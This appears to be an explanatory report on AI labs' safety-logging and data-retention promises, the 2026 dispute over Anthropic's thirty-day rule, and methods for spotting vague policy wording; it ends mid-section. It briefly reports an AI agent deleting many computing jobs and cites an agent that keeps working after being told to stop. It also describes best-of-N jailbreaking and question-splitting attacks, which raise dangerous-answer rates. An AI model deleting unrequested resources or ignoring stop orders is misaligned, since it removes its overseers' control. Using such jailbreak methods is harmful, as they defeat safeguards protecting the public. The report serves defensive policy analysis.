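# Making AI Safety Logging Commitments Precise and Enforceable

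## What AI safety logs are and why labs make promises about them

A safety log is the set of prompts (what a user or a program sends to the model), outputs (what the model returns), metadata and automated scores that an AI company stores to detect and investigate misuse of its models or dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. Companies also keep records for other purposes, such as letting users return to old conversations or training the next model. A logging commitment is a company's stated promise about what goes into its safety log, how long the company keeps it, who sees it and what the company may do with it.

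Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish such commitments. So does Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Some business customers have a stricter arrangement called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the lab does not store their prompts and outputs after answering the request. According to Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, the biggest controversy over retention came in June 2026, when Anthropic began to require thirty days' retention for its most powerful models. Forlini quotes an unnamed adviser to companies who described an "almost allergic reaction" among them. In a risk report that Axios quotes in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and a danger to its business, but thought it essential.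 Anthropic offers its commitments in return for data that many customers would rather not hand over.

### One request, from submission to deletion

An engineer at an insurance company might use software that sends a question about a bug to a model through the API, the interface programs use to reach the model. The path below combines Microsoft's detailed public account of what can happen next with information from OpenAI and Anthropic that fills some of its gaps.

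The request arrives with account metadata, such as the organisation behind it and its usage and billing records. OpenAI calls this "system data" in its developer documentation and treats it separately from customer content. Classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, then check the prompt and the answer. Microsoft's classifiers look for set categories of harm and assign each finding a severity level. OpenAI's safety logs, which it calls abuse monitoring logs, may contain classifier outputs as well as prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to thirty days by default.

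For an ordinary question about a bug, nothing more happens until deletion. But Microsoft also scores each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate (repeated attempts to trick the model past its safety rules, for example). If the pattern is bad, Microsoft may pull a sample of prompts and outputs for review. An AI model usually reviews the sample first, and Microsoft states that its monitoring system does not store text for that step. If the automated result is too uncertain, an authorised employee may look. Microsoft requires that employee to get a team manager's approval, then fetch particular requests by their ID numbers from a secured workstation. The employee confirms or corrects the classification, and the log gains reviewer notes containing that decision and any written reasons for it. If Microsoft confirms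 enough abuse, it emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain before losing access.

When a reviewer looks at logged data, that access should be recorded too. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* commits the company to recording every instance of human access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. Unlike the other logs, this one records what the lab's staff do, and it exists mainly to protect the customer.

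Under the standard terms in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API prompts and outputs within thirty days. If its classifiers flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. A mistaken score could therefore stay on file for five years after Anthropic has deleted the text that would show it was wrong.

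### Why checking each request alone misses some misuse

A lab that stores nothing can still screen each request as it arrives, which is how Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the older safeguards for zero data retention (ZDR) customers. Such screening can catch someone who asks outright for something forbidden, but it is much less effective against someone who spreads the attempt across multiple requests.

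The simplest case is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variant independently has a one per cent chance of getting past the safeguards. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A filter without memory treats the variants as unrelated requests and lets the successful one through, whereas a stored record shows 300 near-copies of the same prompt, which are hard to mistake for ordinary work. Anthropic uses this example to justify its thirty-day rule, but it is a fairly weak argument for keeping logs that long, because an hour of logs would be enough to catch variants that arrive within an hour.

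Computer network intrusions are a better argument for a long window. Axios quotes Aleah Houze, a policy head at OpenAI, on a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation alone could come from a system administrator, but the two together might be the start of an attack.

Real campaigns are larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, which the company labels GTG-10007, that targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided the reconnaissance among many other agents working in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each new session could continue the campaign. A defender who discards every request after answering it has no comparable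 record. The case is good evidence that campaigns span sessions, but Anthropic does not explain which stored records exposed the group, so it is poor evidence for keeping logs for any particular number of days.

Misuse is even harder to detect when it comes through a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, labeled GTG-50029 in the same report, collected exposed keys and rotated among them so that the traffic blended with that of the keys' owners. To notice the intruder, a lab has to know what the owner's traffic normally looks like, and for a ZDR customer it would have no stored content to compare. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security analyst's reading of the lab's report, Anthropic describes attacks in which someone used a compromised account or key against the customer's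 own systems, and says it caught several only by looking across many requests over time. The customer harmed in such an attack may have asked the lab to keep no logs.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites fraudulent job applicants who had a model draft cover letters and answer interview questions, each a harmless request on its own. In the paper's tests on dangerous biology questions, attackers using GPT-5 got correct answers 1.3 per cent of the time when they asked directly and about 51 per cent of the time when they broke the questions into innocent-looking parts.

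Detection therefore requires stored data, but that data need not be text that a lab employee can read. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each new request with stored numerical representations of earlier ones, without information about who sent any of them. The system recognised over three quarters of malicious aims with a false-alarm rate below two in a thousand. Whether to store data is a separate choice from where to keep it and who can open it, and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing both depend on that separation.

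### What retention costs the customer

Any stored copy can be stolen. Anthropic's threat report describes affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective who broke into one software provider and from there extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That provider was not an AI lab, but a lab's customers face the same kind of risk, because a business that has secured its own network still depends on the security of every supplier that holds its data.

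Confidentiality duties apply even if nobody steals or opens the log. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many of the company's customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. A reviewer at the lab is an outsider under such rules. If the lab holds the data, the customer also has to tell its own customers and update its contracts with them.

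Keeping a log also creates records that courts and government investigators can demand, since a lab can hand over only what it has. Anthropic acknowledges on its transparency pages that it processes data requests from governments and law enforcement. A court can also impose a legal hold, which requires a lab to preserve records it would otherwise delete. Some disclosure is routine. For example, Anthropic lists 12,614 reports of child sexual abuse material for the first half of 2026 that came from matching uploads against known files.

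Executives complain most loudly about labs reusing their companies' data. Forlini describes a fear that labs will learn a company's trade secrets from its prompts and then help its competitors or compete with it themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Palantir's, Alex Karp, both warned companies of this in July 2026, though their own companies also sell AI products. OpenAI and Anthropic have stated that they do not train on enterprise data. Security specialists told Forlini that a lab might still learn how its customers operate by subtler means, which a denial limited to training would not cover.

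The worry is better founded for consumers. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's privacy policy about conversations flagged for safety review. It says the company will use them to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training, for purposes that include detecting harmful content and safety research. Under that clause, a safety flag changes what the lab may do with the text as well as how long it may keep it.

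### Consumer accounts, business accounts and ZDR

How much of this affects a customer depends on the type of account. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, differ between its business page, its consumer page (*How long do you store my data?*) and its page on ZDR agreements. Different rules apply to its most capable models.

| Account | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Flagged content | Classifier scores |
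|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer (Free, Pro, Max) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| Business, through the API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years | Up to 7 years if flagged |
| ZDR | No storage, apart from legal and misuse exceptions | Storage where needed to combat misuse | Anthropic keeps them; the ZDR page gives no period |

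ZDR still lets labs keep some data. It applies to content, so Anthropic still keeps ZDR customers' classifier results to enforce its usage policy. It also applies only to certain products and features, so a file that a ZDR customer uploads through Anthropic's file-storage feature stays there until the customer deletes it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request, but adds in a footnote that it will keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. Consumers cannot get ZDR from OpenAI, even on paid ChatGPT plans.

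A lab may also store the same text in two places. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes its abuse monitoring logs from "application state", the data a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation. Its Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR options both remove nearly all customer content from the logs, but only ZDR also stops some features from storing application state.

Not everyone uses the term this way. The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, warns that a provider may keep abuse monitoring logs, often for thirty days, even when the model itself runs under zero data retention, and that human moderators may read those logs. Under OpenAI's definition, that should not happen, with the narrow exceptions above. A law firm that sees "zero data retention" in a contract therefore has to ask which stored data the term covers.

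### The two sides of a commitment

People usually read a logging commitment as a privacy promise that limits what the lab keeps. The lab is also promising the public, and the customers whose keys might be stolen, that it will keep enough records to find out what happened when something goes wrong.

Two incidents at Anthropic, both described on ai.rud.is, show why records matter. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who rate model answers used Claude without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the recording of classifier flags, across about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could later run a new classifier over them. This flagged 62 transcripts outside authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. In the other incident, an AI agent deleted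 a large number of computing jobs while working for an employee whose usage was not logged. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but admits it cannot confirm this because no record exists.

An outsider would not have seen either failure. Anthropic itself missed the absence of flags for eleven months. Failures to delete data are no easier to observe, because a customer cannot inspect a lab's servers for a copy that should not be there. Microsoft lets approved customers check that storage for abuse monitoring is off by looking for a "ContentLogging" attribute with the value "false" in their account details. This is more useful than a policy statement alone, but it is still Microsoft's own report of a setting, and the customer has to trust that the setting covers every place where the text might go.

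Outsiders cannot watch what a lab does, so its commitments must be precise enough for someone with access to check the lab's conduct against them later. A complete commitment answers five questions.

1. **What data does it cover?** A promise about "prompts and outputs" leaves out account metadata, classifier scores, reviewer notes and the access log.
2. **Which uses does it allow?** Investigating an attack, training a misuse classifier and training the next model are different uses of the same text, and a customer may accept the first and refuse the others.
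3. **How long does the lab keep each kind of record?** The answer has to include whatever extends the period, such as a flag or a legal hold.
4. **Who has access?** Candidates include automated systems, the lab's reviewers, its contractors, cloud companies and governments.
5. **What follows a breach?** The word covers both a theft of the logs and a failure by the lab to keep its promise. In Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the page that lists the models under its thirty-day rule, the company refers to breach notification under its customers' agreements. It names no consequence there for keeping a record too long or using it for the wrong purpose.

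## What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised since June 2026

### The thirty-day rule of 9 June

Anthropic's thirty-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company launched two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that pass most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, went only to approved partners, at first mostly organisations that defend computer networks. Anthropic calls models of this strength "Mythos-class".

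In the launch announcement, Anthropic said it would keep all traffic on these models for thirty days, whether a customer bought access directly or through another company's cloud. It promised not to use the data "to train new Claude models, or for any non-safety-related purpose", to log all human access to it, and to delete it after thirty days "in almost all cases". Anthropic wanted the data to help defend against new kinds of attack, including those spread over many requests, and to find harmless requests that its classifiers had stopped by mistake. It had deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and they intervened in fewer than five per cent of sessions.

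The rule affected business customers with ZDR. It changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), a research firm's briefing, warned that the rule overrides ZDR agreements that companies had already negotiated, with no opt-out. That is right for traffic on the new models, but customers who did nothing kept ZDR and could not use those models. According to Anthropic's retention page, customers had to turn on retention for a particular workspace (a subdivision of their account) to get access, and their other workspaces kept ZDR.

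Customers of Bedrock, the Amazon service that resells Claude, received conflicting information about where their data would go. At launch, Amazon warned that a customer's data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", according to the announcement quoted by TomAnthony, a user of the programming forum Hacker News, in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. But Anthropic states in the July and October copies of its retention page that data from Bedrock "stays in AWS". Amazon and Anthropic may have changed the arrangement in between. Both statements could also be true if the data sits on Amazon's servers but under Anthropic's control. A bank whose contracts forbid it to send data outside Amazon's cloud would need to know which explanation is correct.

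### Customers who held back

Microsoft reacted within a day. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers evaluated the retention requirements, because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* adds that the model did not appear in the menu that Microsoft's staff saw in GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant. The Claude models that did appear all ran under ZDR.

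The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning tests, worried instead about exposing its questions. Its verified results depend on keeping them secret, because a developer could train a model on leaked ones. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the foundation declined to run those tests on Fable 5 but said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. A promise about how Anthropic would use the data could not fully meet this objection, because the foundation did not want anyone else to hold the questions.

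On launch day, the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe endorsed the June rule on Anthropic's retention page, and Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's openness about how it handles data. By September, Stripe had also endorsed Anthropic's plan to let customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, which suggests that even a supporter of the rule preferred to hold the data itself.

Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models on the evening of 12 June for an unrelated reason, which interrupted the argument. Its statement cited the US government. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the retention rule still in force, as Lutkus (2026) noted in an update to *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, his warning for regulated professions.

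### "Almost all cases" and "new Claude models"

One Hacker News commenter took "almost all cases" in the launch announcement to mean that Anthropic could keep data for as long as it wanted, even if it usually would not. Others thought this unfair. One replied that a company has to obey subpoenas whatever its retention policy, and that nobody expects it to list every law that might apply. Another pointed out that a reviewer who finds evidence of a crime in a flagged conversation may have a legal duty not to destroy that evidence.

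These replies explain why no lab can promise deletion in every case, but they cover only exceptions required by law. Anthropic had also reserved an exception for its own purposes, and the launch announcement referred readers to the retention page to learn what it was.

The sentence containing the phrase "new Claude models" also rules out every use unrelated to safety, which would include training a commercial model under another name. The more suspicious reading of the phrase, that Anthropic could train any model it did not call Claude, therefore goes too far. The wording does leave room for training a misuse classifier, which is related to safety and is not a Claude model in the ordinary sense. Read literally, it would also permit further safety training of an existing Claude model.

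How much room this leaves depends on what Anthropic decides to count as safety. The launch announcement lists distillation, or training a rival model on Claude's answers, among the dangers Anthropic's classifiers look for. Anthropic argues that distilled copies could spread dangerous abilities without any safeguards. Preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's business, so at least one of its safety purposes is also commercial.

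Another Hacker News commenter imagined a classifier meant to detect use in banned countries that flagged anything containing Mandarin. Anthropic could then keep the text indefinitely on safety grounds and have an AI search it for new machine-learning techniques. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and mining customers' text for ideas would break its promise about non-safety uses. But within seven weeks, Anthropic's published policy changed to let a classifier's flag alone extend storage.

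### How Anthropic rewrote its retention page

In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, another Hacker News user, lebovic (2026), copied most of the retention page on launch day. The passage on how Anthropic protects the data differs in several ways between that text and copies from 26 July and 23 October. The two later copies are identical on every point below.

| Subject | 9 June | 26 July and 23 October |
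|---|---|---|
| Why Anthropic keeps the data | "for trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" |
| When staff may read it | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for "potential harm" |
| Reviewers' tools | Tooling that "prevents export, copying, or downloading" | No such promise |
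| What Anthropic keeps past thirty days | Data that is "part of a safety investigation" or that the law requires it to keep | Data "flagged by our automated trust and safety systems" or that the law requires it to keep |
| Record of human access | A tamper-proof log of every instance | The same |

Dropping "serious" lowers the threshold for human review, but adding "for example" probably matters more. In June Anthropic listed two circumstances in which an employee could read a conversation, so a customer could object to access for any other reason. Since July it has given one example instead of a complete list, and a customer no longer has that basis for objecting. A customer can still insist that only approved reviewers read conversations and that their access is logged.

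Anthropic may have kept the tooling and may still restrict its reviewers as before, even though the current page has no promise about export. If the restrictions have changed, a customer who reads only that page cannot cite a statement that the company has broken.

The change to the thirty-day limit has the largest practical effect. A classifier can flag a prompt automatically, whereas a person has to open an investigation. Anthropic's general terms let it keep flagged content for up to two years, so a false alarm could make storage last about twenty-four times as long. Anthropic still describes such cases as "rare", but it does not explain on the page whether requests that Fable 5's cautious classifiers block also count as flagged. If they do, the exception could apply to several sessions in every hundred.

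Anthropic's practice may not have changed. The Decoder reported in June that the company would keep Fable 5 prompts for up to two years after a flagged violation, which is what the general terms provided. If the practice didn't change, the July text describes the original rule more accurately, and customers who switched on retention in June, relying on the words "safety investigation", had agreed to more than the page described.

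The June restriction on reading conversations applied to "employees". A later edit changed this to "personnel", which may favour the customer because the word more naturally includes contractors.

Someone who opens the page for the first time cannot see any of this, because neither of the later copies contains a note of what changed or when. In both, Anthropic still writes that the policy "described below" takes effect on 9 June 2026, although the description is not the one it published on that date.

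By October Anthropic had also removed both of the page's references to a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the controls against them. According to Forrester, that paper explained when Anthropic keeps data beyond thirty days. The paper may still be available in the company's Trust Center, where the October page directs customers for documentation on setting up retention.

A second Anthropic page, *Covered Models*, has a different rule, labelled "30-day minimum retention", under which the company keeps prompts and outputs for "at least 30 days". Hacker News commenters quoted the minimum in June, and it was still on the page on 24 November. The page also still had the exception for a "safety investigation", which Anthropic had removed from the retention page by late July. Unless Anthropic has revised the retention page since October, a customer whose prompt triggered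 a flag that nobody investigated could expect deletion based on one page and storage based on the other. Because the *Covered Models* rule sets only a minimum, it gives no firm deletion date even for an ordinary prompt.

*Covered Models* also determines which models the rule applies to. In it, Anthropic mentions "capability thresholds" without specifying any, and reserves the right to designate more models. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, bringing the total to six.

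### OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's retreat

In its August risk report, Anthropic called its rule essential and expected it to harm its business most "if competitors do not follow". Its largest competitor declined to do so about a week later.

On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its frontier models. It agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and added the example of an AI agent that keeps working after the user tells it to stop. But without naming Anthropic, it objected that "some recent frontier-model deployments" required customers to let a provider keep sensitive content, which many organisations could not accept without breaking their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which monitors patterns across requests without showing the content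 to its staff.

OpenAI stressed that customers need predictability, but it was also advertising to customers whom Anthropic had just annoyed. It had not finished PSP, the system meant to make ZDR safe. It was still testing PSP with early customers and promised a white paper for September.

News of Anthropic's alternative leaked the next day, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, another article in The Batch. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, the day it released Fable 5.1, but planned to roll it out in phases from the autumn. Under EFS, automated monitoring continues but the customer can store the data. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* presents the day's announcements as an effort to answer customers' complaints. Anthropic said it had designed EFS with more than a hundred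 customers, and that its discussions had included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important.

In that announcement Anthropic defended the June rule while relaxing it. It cited the theft of customers' credentials as a reason for monitoring and denied that it had wanted the data for training. It also said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. This pledge about training is broader than the June promise, which was limited to "new Claude models".

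Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1. For them, the rule that Anthropic had called essential lasted less than three months. Anthropic may have judged that established businesses using the model internally pose little risk, or it may have been losing sales. The conditions on the offer fit both explanations equally well.

The conditions still applied in late November, and the offer by then also covered Fable 5.2. It excludes the Mythos models. Customers may use ZDR only for their own internal business applications, so a software company that builds Claude into a product for sale needs separate terms before its clients can have ZDR. Real-time classifiers still check every request. Anthropic describes the arrangement as temporary and may "modify or withdraw" it, including in response to misuse.

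Every other business customer remains under the June rule. As of 24 November, Anthropic still described EFS as a future release, with a phased rollout to begin in autumn 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest general model, likewise offers ZDR to eligible customers "until EFS is available". The data retention section of *Covered Models* still states flatly that ZDR is unavailable wherever customers can access these models. The same page offers ZDR further down, and customers have to infer that this offer overrides the earlier statement.

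### What OpenAI reserves the right to do

OpenAI's August announcement reads as a simpler promise than Anthropic's. The detailed terms are in OpenAI's developer documentation, and the 23 November version gives the company several ways to store more than the announcement suggests.

For customers without special terms, OpenAI may keep abuse monitoring logs beyond the usual thirty days if the law requires it or if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". The harm need not be serious. Customers can dispute whether keeping the logs is "reasonably necessary", but Anthropic's reference to automated flags gives them no comparable standard. However, Anthropic's general terms limit the storage of flagged text to two years, while OpenAI sets no maximum for its exception.

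Customers must apply for ZDR. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring "for specific customers", provided it notifies them in advance and in writing. A customer who loses either for a given model moves to one of two other arrangements, whose names are easy to confuse.

| | Private Retention with PSP | Safety Retention |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI may impose it | After written notice, with no further condition | After written notice, if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity" |
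| What it may store | Customer content, in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages | Content that classifiers detect as a possible breach of its usage policies or the customer's agreement |
| Whether its staff may read the content | Only if the law requires it | Yes |

Private Retention, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", therefore prevents people from reading a customer's data but still allows OpenAI to store it. OpenAI can impose it without suspecting wrongdoing. In a note on one of its newer services, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests under this arrangement for automated review, so it can store requests that no classifier flagged.

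Safety Retention stores less data but lets more people see it. OpenAI can impose it only over "severe risk activity", but once it is in place, staff may review anything that a classifier marks as a potential violation of the usage policies or the customer's agreement, and neither is limited to severe risks. If OpenAI moved a company to Safety Retention over a suspected cyberattack, staff could then read prompts from the company's employees over a much less serious potential violation.

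OpenAI can move a customer to Safety Retention without contradicting its August statement that its staff cannot review ZDR customers' content, because the customer then no longer has ZDR for that model. The statement describes ZDR accurately but does not guarantee that a customer will keep it. The ZDR exception for images that may show child sexual abuse also applies to Private Retention.

Losing ZDR can have other disadvantages. OpenAI lists thirteen endpoints (the addresses software uses to reach OpenAI's different features) as eligible for ZDR, but only three as eligible for Private Retention or Safety Retention. In Europe, any of these arrangements qualifies a customer to store its data locally, but in eight other regions, including Japan and the United Kingdom, OpenAI requires ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. A Japanese customer moved to Safety Retention might therefore also lose local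 storage for the affected model.

PSP has advanced since August. The November documentation offers it with ZDR to customers who set up storage they control, and refers to a published technical white paper. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are therefore closer than the August announcements made them look. Both companies grant ZDR only to approved customers and can withdraw it. The main difference is that Anthropic requires retention for its strongest models unless it exempts a customer, whereas OpenAI must make a decision about a specific customer before it withdraws ZDR.

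### Buying the same models through a cloud company

Many businesses use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the cloud company's terms also matter. Anthropic applies its thirty-day retention default on all three. On Google's cloud, the customer must turn retention on, and Anthropic says the data stays with Google. On Microsoft's Foundry service, a customer with ZDR must create a separate Azure subscription for the covered models.

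Customers who used OpenAI's models through a cloud company did not always get ZDR either. In the discussion that TomAnthony started in June, another user quoted Amazon's documentation for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Bedrock, under which flagged traffic was retained for up to thirty days for automated abuse detection. This rule was narrower than Anthropic's, which covered all traffic.

Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 in June, but it offers the model to customers as a preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, if an administrator opts in. Microsoft warns that when a model requires data retention, the model's provider "controls how data is stored and processed", and that processing may take place outside the customer's geographic region. Anthropic's commercial terms and retention page then govern the data, so a company that has negotiated privacy terms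 with Microsoft also has to read Anthropic's.

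## Finding vague and contradictory wording

The arguments over "almost all cases" and "new Claude models" began after Anthropic had published the words. A lab can have those arguments earlier, over a draft, with methods that researchers developed for privacy policies. Suppose an invented company, Larkfield AI, drafts this safety logging commitment:

1. We never store your prompts or outputs after answering a request.
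2. If our classifiers flag a request, we keep the prompt and output for safety review.
3. We may also keep some other content where necessary.
4. We delete stored content after 30 days or when you close your account.
5. We generally use stored content only for safety purposes.
6. An employee must get approval before reading stored content.
7. We do not share stored content with third parties.
8. Our contractors help us to review flagged requests.

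A vague term, such as "necessary", has no clear boundary, so nobody can tell which cases it covers. An ambiguous sentence has two or more readings, each of which may be precise. For example, Larkfield's fourth sentence could be read as allowing it to delete content on the earlier of two dates or on the later one. An incomplete sentence leaves out a fact the reader needs, such as who gives the approval.

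Contradictions can be logical or pragmatic. In a logical contradiction, the two statements cannot both be true, as with "never store" and "keep". *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) uses "pragmatic contradiction" for a subtler problem, in which a company can defend its promise and its description of a practice separately, but the practice undermines the impression the promise created. Larkfield's sentences about third parties and contractors have this problem.

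Researchers do not all define vagueness and ambiguity the same way. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) treats ambiguity as a broad category that includes missing information, multiple meanings and vagueness. Separate terms are more useful in drafting because a drafter fixes a vague word by defining what it covers and an ambiguous sentence by choosing one meaning.

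Bradley points out in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* that decision-makers inside the company usually interpret its policy, to check whether something they propose to do is consistent with it. A policy therefore constrains the company only if a reading that favors the company still protects the data. The last column below applies that test to Larkfield.

| Wording | Flaw | What Larkfield could do and still claim to keep its promise |
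|---|---|---|
| "never store" and "keep the prompt and output" | Logical contradiction | Store every flagged request |
| "may", "some", "where necessary" | Vagueness | Decide for itself which other requests to keep |
| "after 30 days or when you close your account" | Ambiguity | Keep a prompt for years, until the customer leaves |
| "generally", "safety purposes" | Vagueness | Make unstated exceptions, or call a commercial project safety work |
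| "must get approval" | Incompleteness | Let any colleague approve access for any reason |
| "do not share" and "our contractors" | Pragmatic contradiction | Show prompts to an outside firm and count its staff as part of Larkfield |

The draft also has no rule for classifier scores. An editor who checks only the sentences already in the draft will miss this omission. To find it, the editor needs a separate list of what a commitment should cover, such as the five questions about data, uses, time, access and breach.

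### Scoring vague words

Bhatia and colleagues collected vague terms from 15 privacy policies and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What the reader cannot tell | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | What triggers the action | "as needed", "necessary", "appropriate", "depending" |
| Generalisation | How far the statement has exceptions | "generally", "typically", "usually", "primarily" |
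| Modality | Whether the action happens at all | "may", "might", "could", "possibly" |
| Numeric quantifier | How much or how many | "some", "certain", "most", "various" |

Larkfield's third sentence combines three of the categories. A reader cannot tell whether the company keeps other content, how much it keeps, or under what circumstances.

Bhatia and colleagues ran a paired-comparison experiment to measure how vague the terms are. Participants in this kind of experiment see two versions of a statement, such as "We share your personal information as needed" and "We generally may share some of your personal information", and pick the clearer one. People find this easier than rating one sentence out of ten, and they do not have to agree on what each score means.

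The Bradley-Terry model then converts the choices into scores. It assumes that the chance of a reader judging phrase A vaguer than phrase B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A is vaguer than B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The difference between the scores, a − b, is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a reader calls A the vaguer phrase. Suppose 75 of 100 readers judge "we may keep flagged prompts" vaguer than "we keep flagged prompts". The odds are 3 to 1, so the scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. If 80 of 100 readers judge "we keep flagged prompts as needed" vaguer than the version with "may", the odds are 4 to 1, which adds ln 4, or about 1.4. If we set the plain sentence's score to zero, the version with "may" scores 1.1 and the version with "as needed" scores 2.5.

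These scores also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made yet, which is that about 92 readers in 100 (odds of 12 to 1) would find "as needed" vaguer than the plain sentence. If only 70 did, people would not be judging vagueness on a single scale, and the scores would be misleading. When researchers have data on every pair, they choose the scores that make all the observed choices most likely.

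Bhatia and colleagues used the model to rank vague terms, alone and in combination, and their theory predicts how adding a term raises or lowers a statement's vagueness. Researchers working on this scoring method have advised drafters to avoid combinations that include a generalisation, so Larkfield's "generally" would be one of the first words to consider deleting.

Vagueness also affects what readers are willing to do. Bhatia and colleagues ran factorial vignette surveys, in which participants respond to short scenarios that vary in several details at once. Participants were less willing to accept the privacy risk and share their personal information as the wording became vaguer. The surveys measured stated willingness in imagined situations, so they can't be used to estimate how many customers a lab would lose. They do suggest that vague wording has a downside for a lab, even though it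 gives the lab more freedom.

Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, extended the scoring from phrases to whole policies, to compare government-required notices with voluntary ones and help regulators find the worst. But a required notice covers only part of what a company publishes. US banks must issue a standard two-page privacy notice, yet their websites and apps need additional notices and opt-outs. Xian, Tran and colleagues, in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, examined these layers at 2,073 banks, which hold 97 per cent of federally insured bank assets. A lab could likewise undermine a clear logging commitment with a conflicting statement on a help page.

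Checking a draft against a list of vague words also produces false positives and false negatives. It flags "you may delete your chats", even though "may" gives the customer a right there, and it misses "safety purposes", arguably the vaguest phrase in Larkfield's draft, because neither word is on the list.

### Using two readers to find ambiguity

Drafters have trouble noticing ambiguity in their own wording because they know what they meant. Two people who read the text independently are more likely to find it.

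For *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels* (Marotta-Wurgler and Stein, 2025), pairs of law students answered 64 multiple-choice questions about the privacy policies of 149 companies, including any documents the policies incorporated. The students had training in contracts and in reading privacy policies, and the median policy took them 89 minutes. The two students in a pair gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.55. Most of the disagreement came from seven questions, which may mean that companies are more opaque, or keep more flexibility, on a few subjects.

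Marotta-Wurgler and Stein kept such disagreement as evidence that the text had more than one reasonable reading, whereas other researchers often treat it as error and remove it. To rule out other causes, they met with the students for ten weeks and checked whether each disagreement came from a badly worded question, unsuitable answer choices, a legal default that the choices ignored, a student's mistake or the policy itself. They corrected the first four kinds of problem and kept the disagreements that came from the policy.

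Larkfield could do this on a small scale by asking two people outside the drafting team when it will delete an unflagged prompt sent today. If one answers "in 30 days" and the other answers "when we leave", the fourth sentence needs rewriting.

The same exercise finds gaps if reviewers base their questions on the verbs. For "keep", they ask what is kept, for how long, where and why. For "read", they ask who can read it, with whose approval and for what reason. An unanswered question means a term is missing, unless another document supplies it.

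### How PolicyLint finds contradictions

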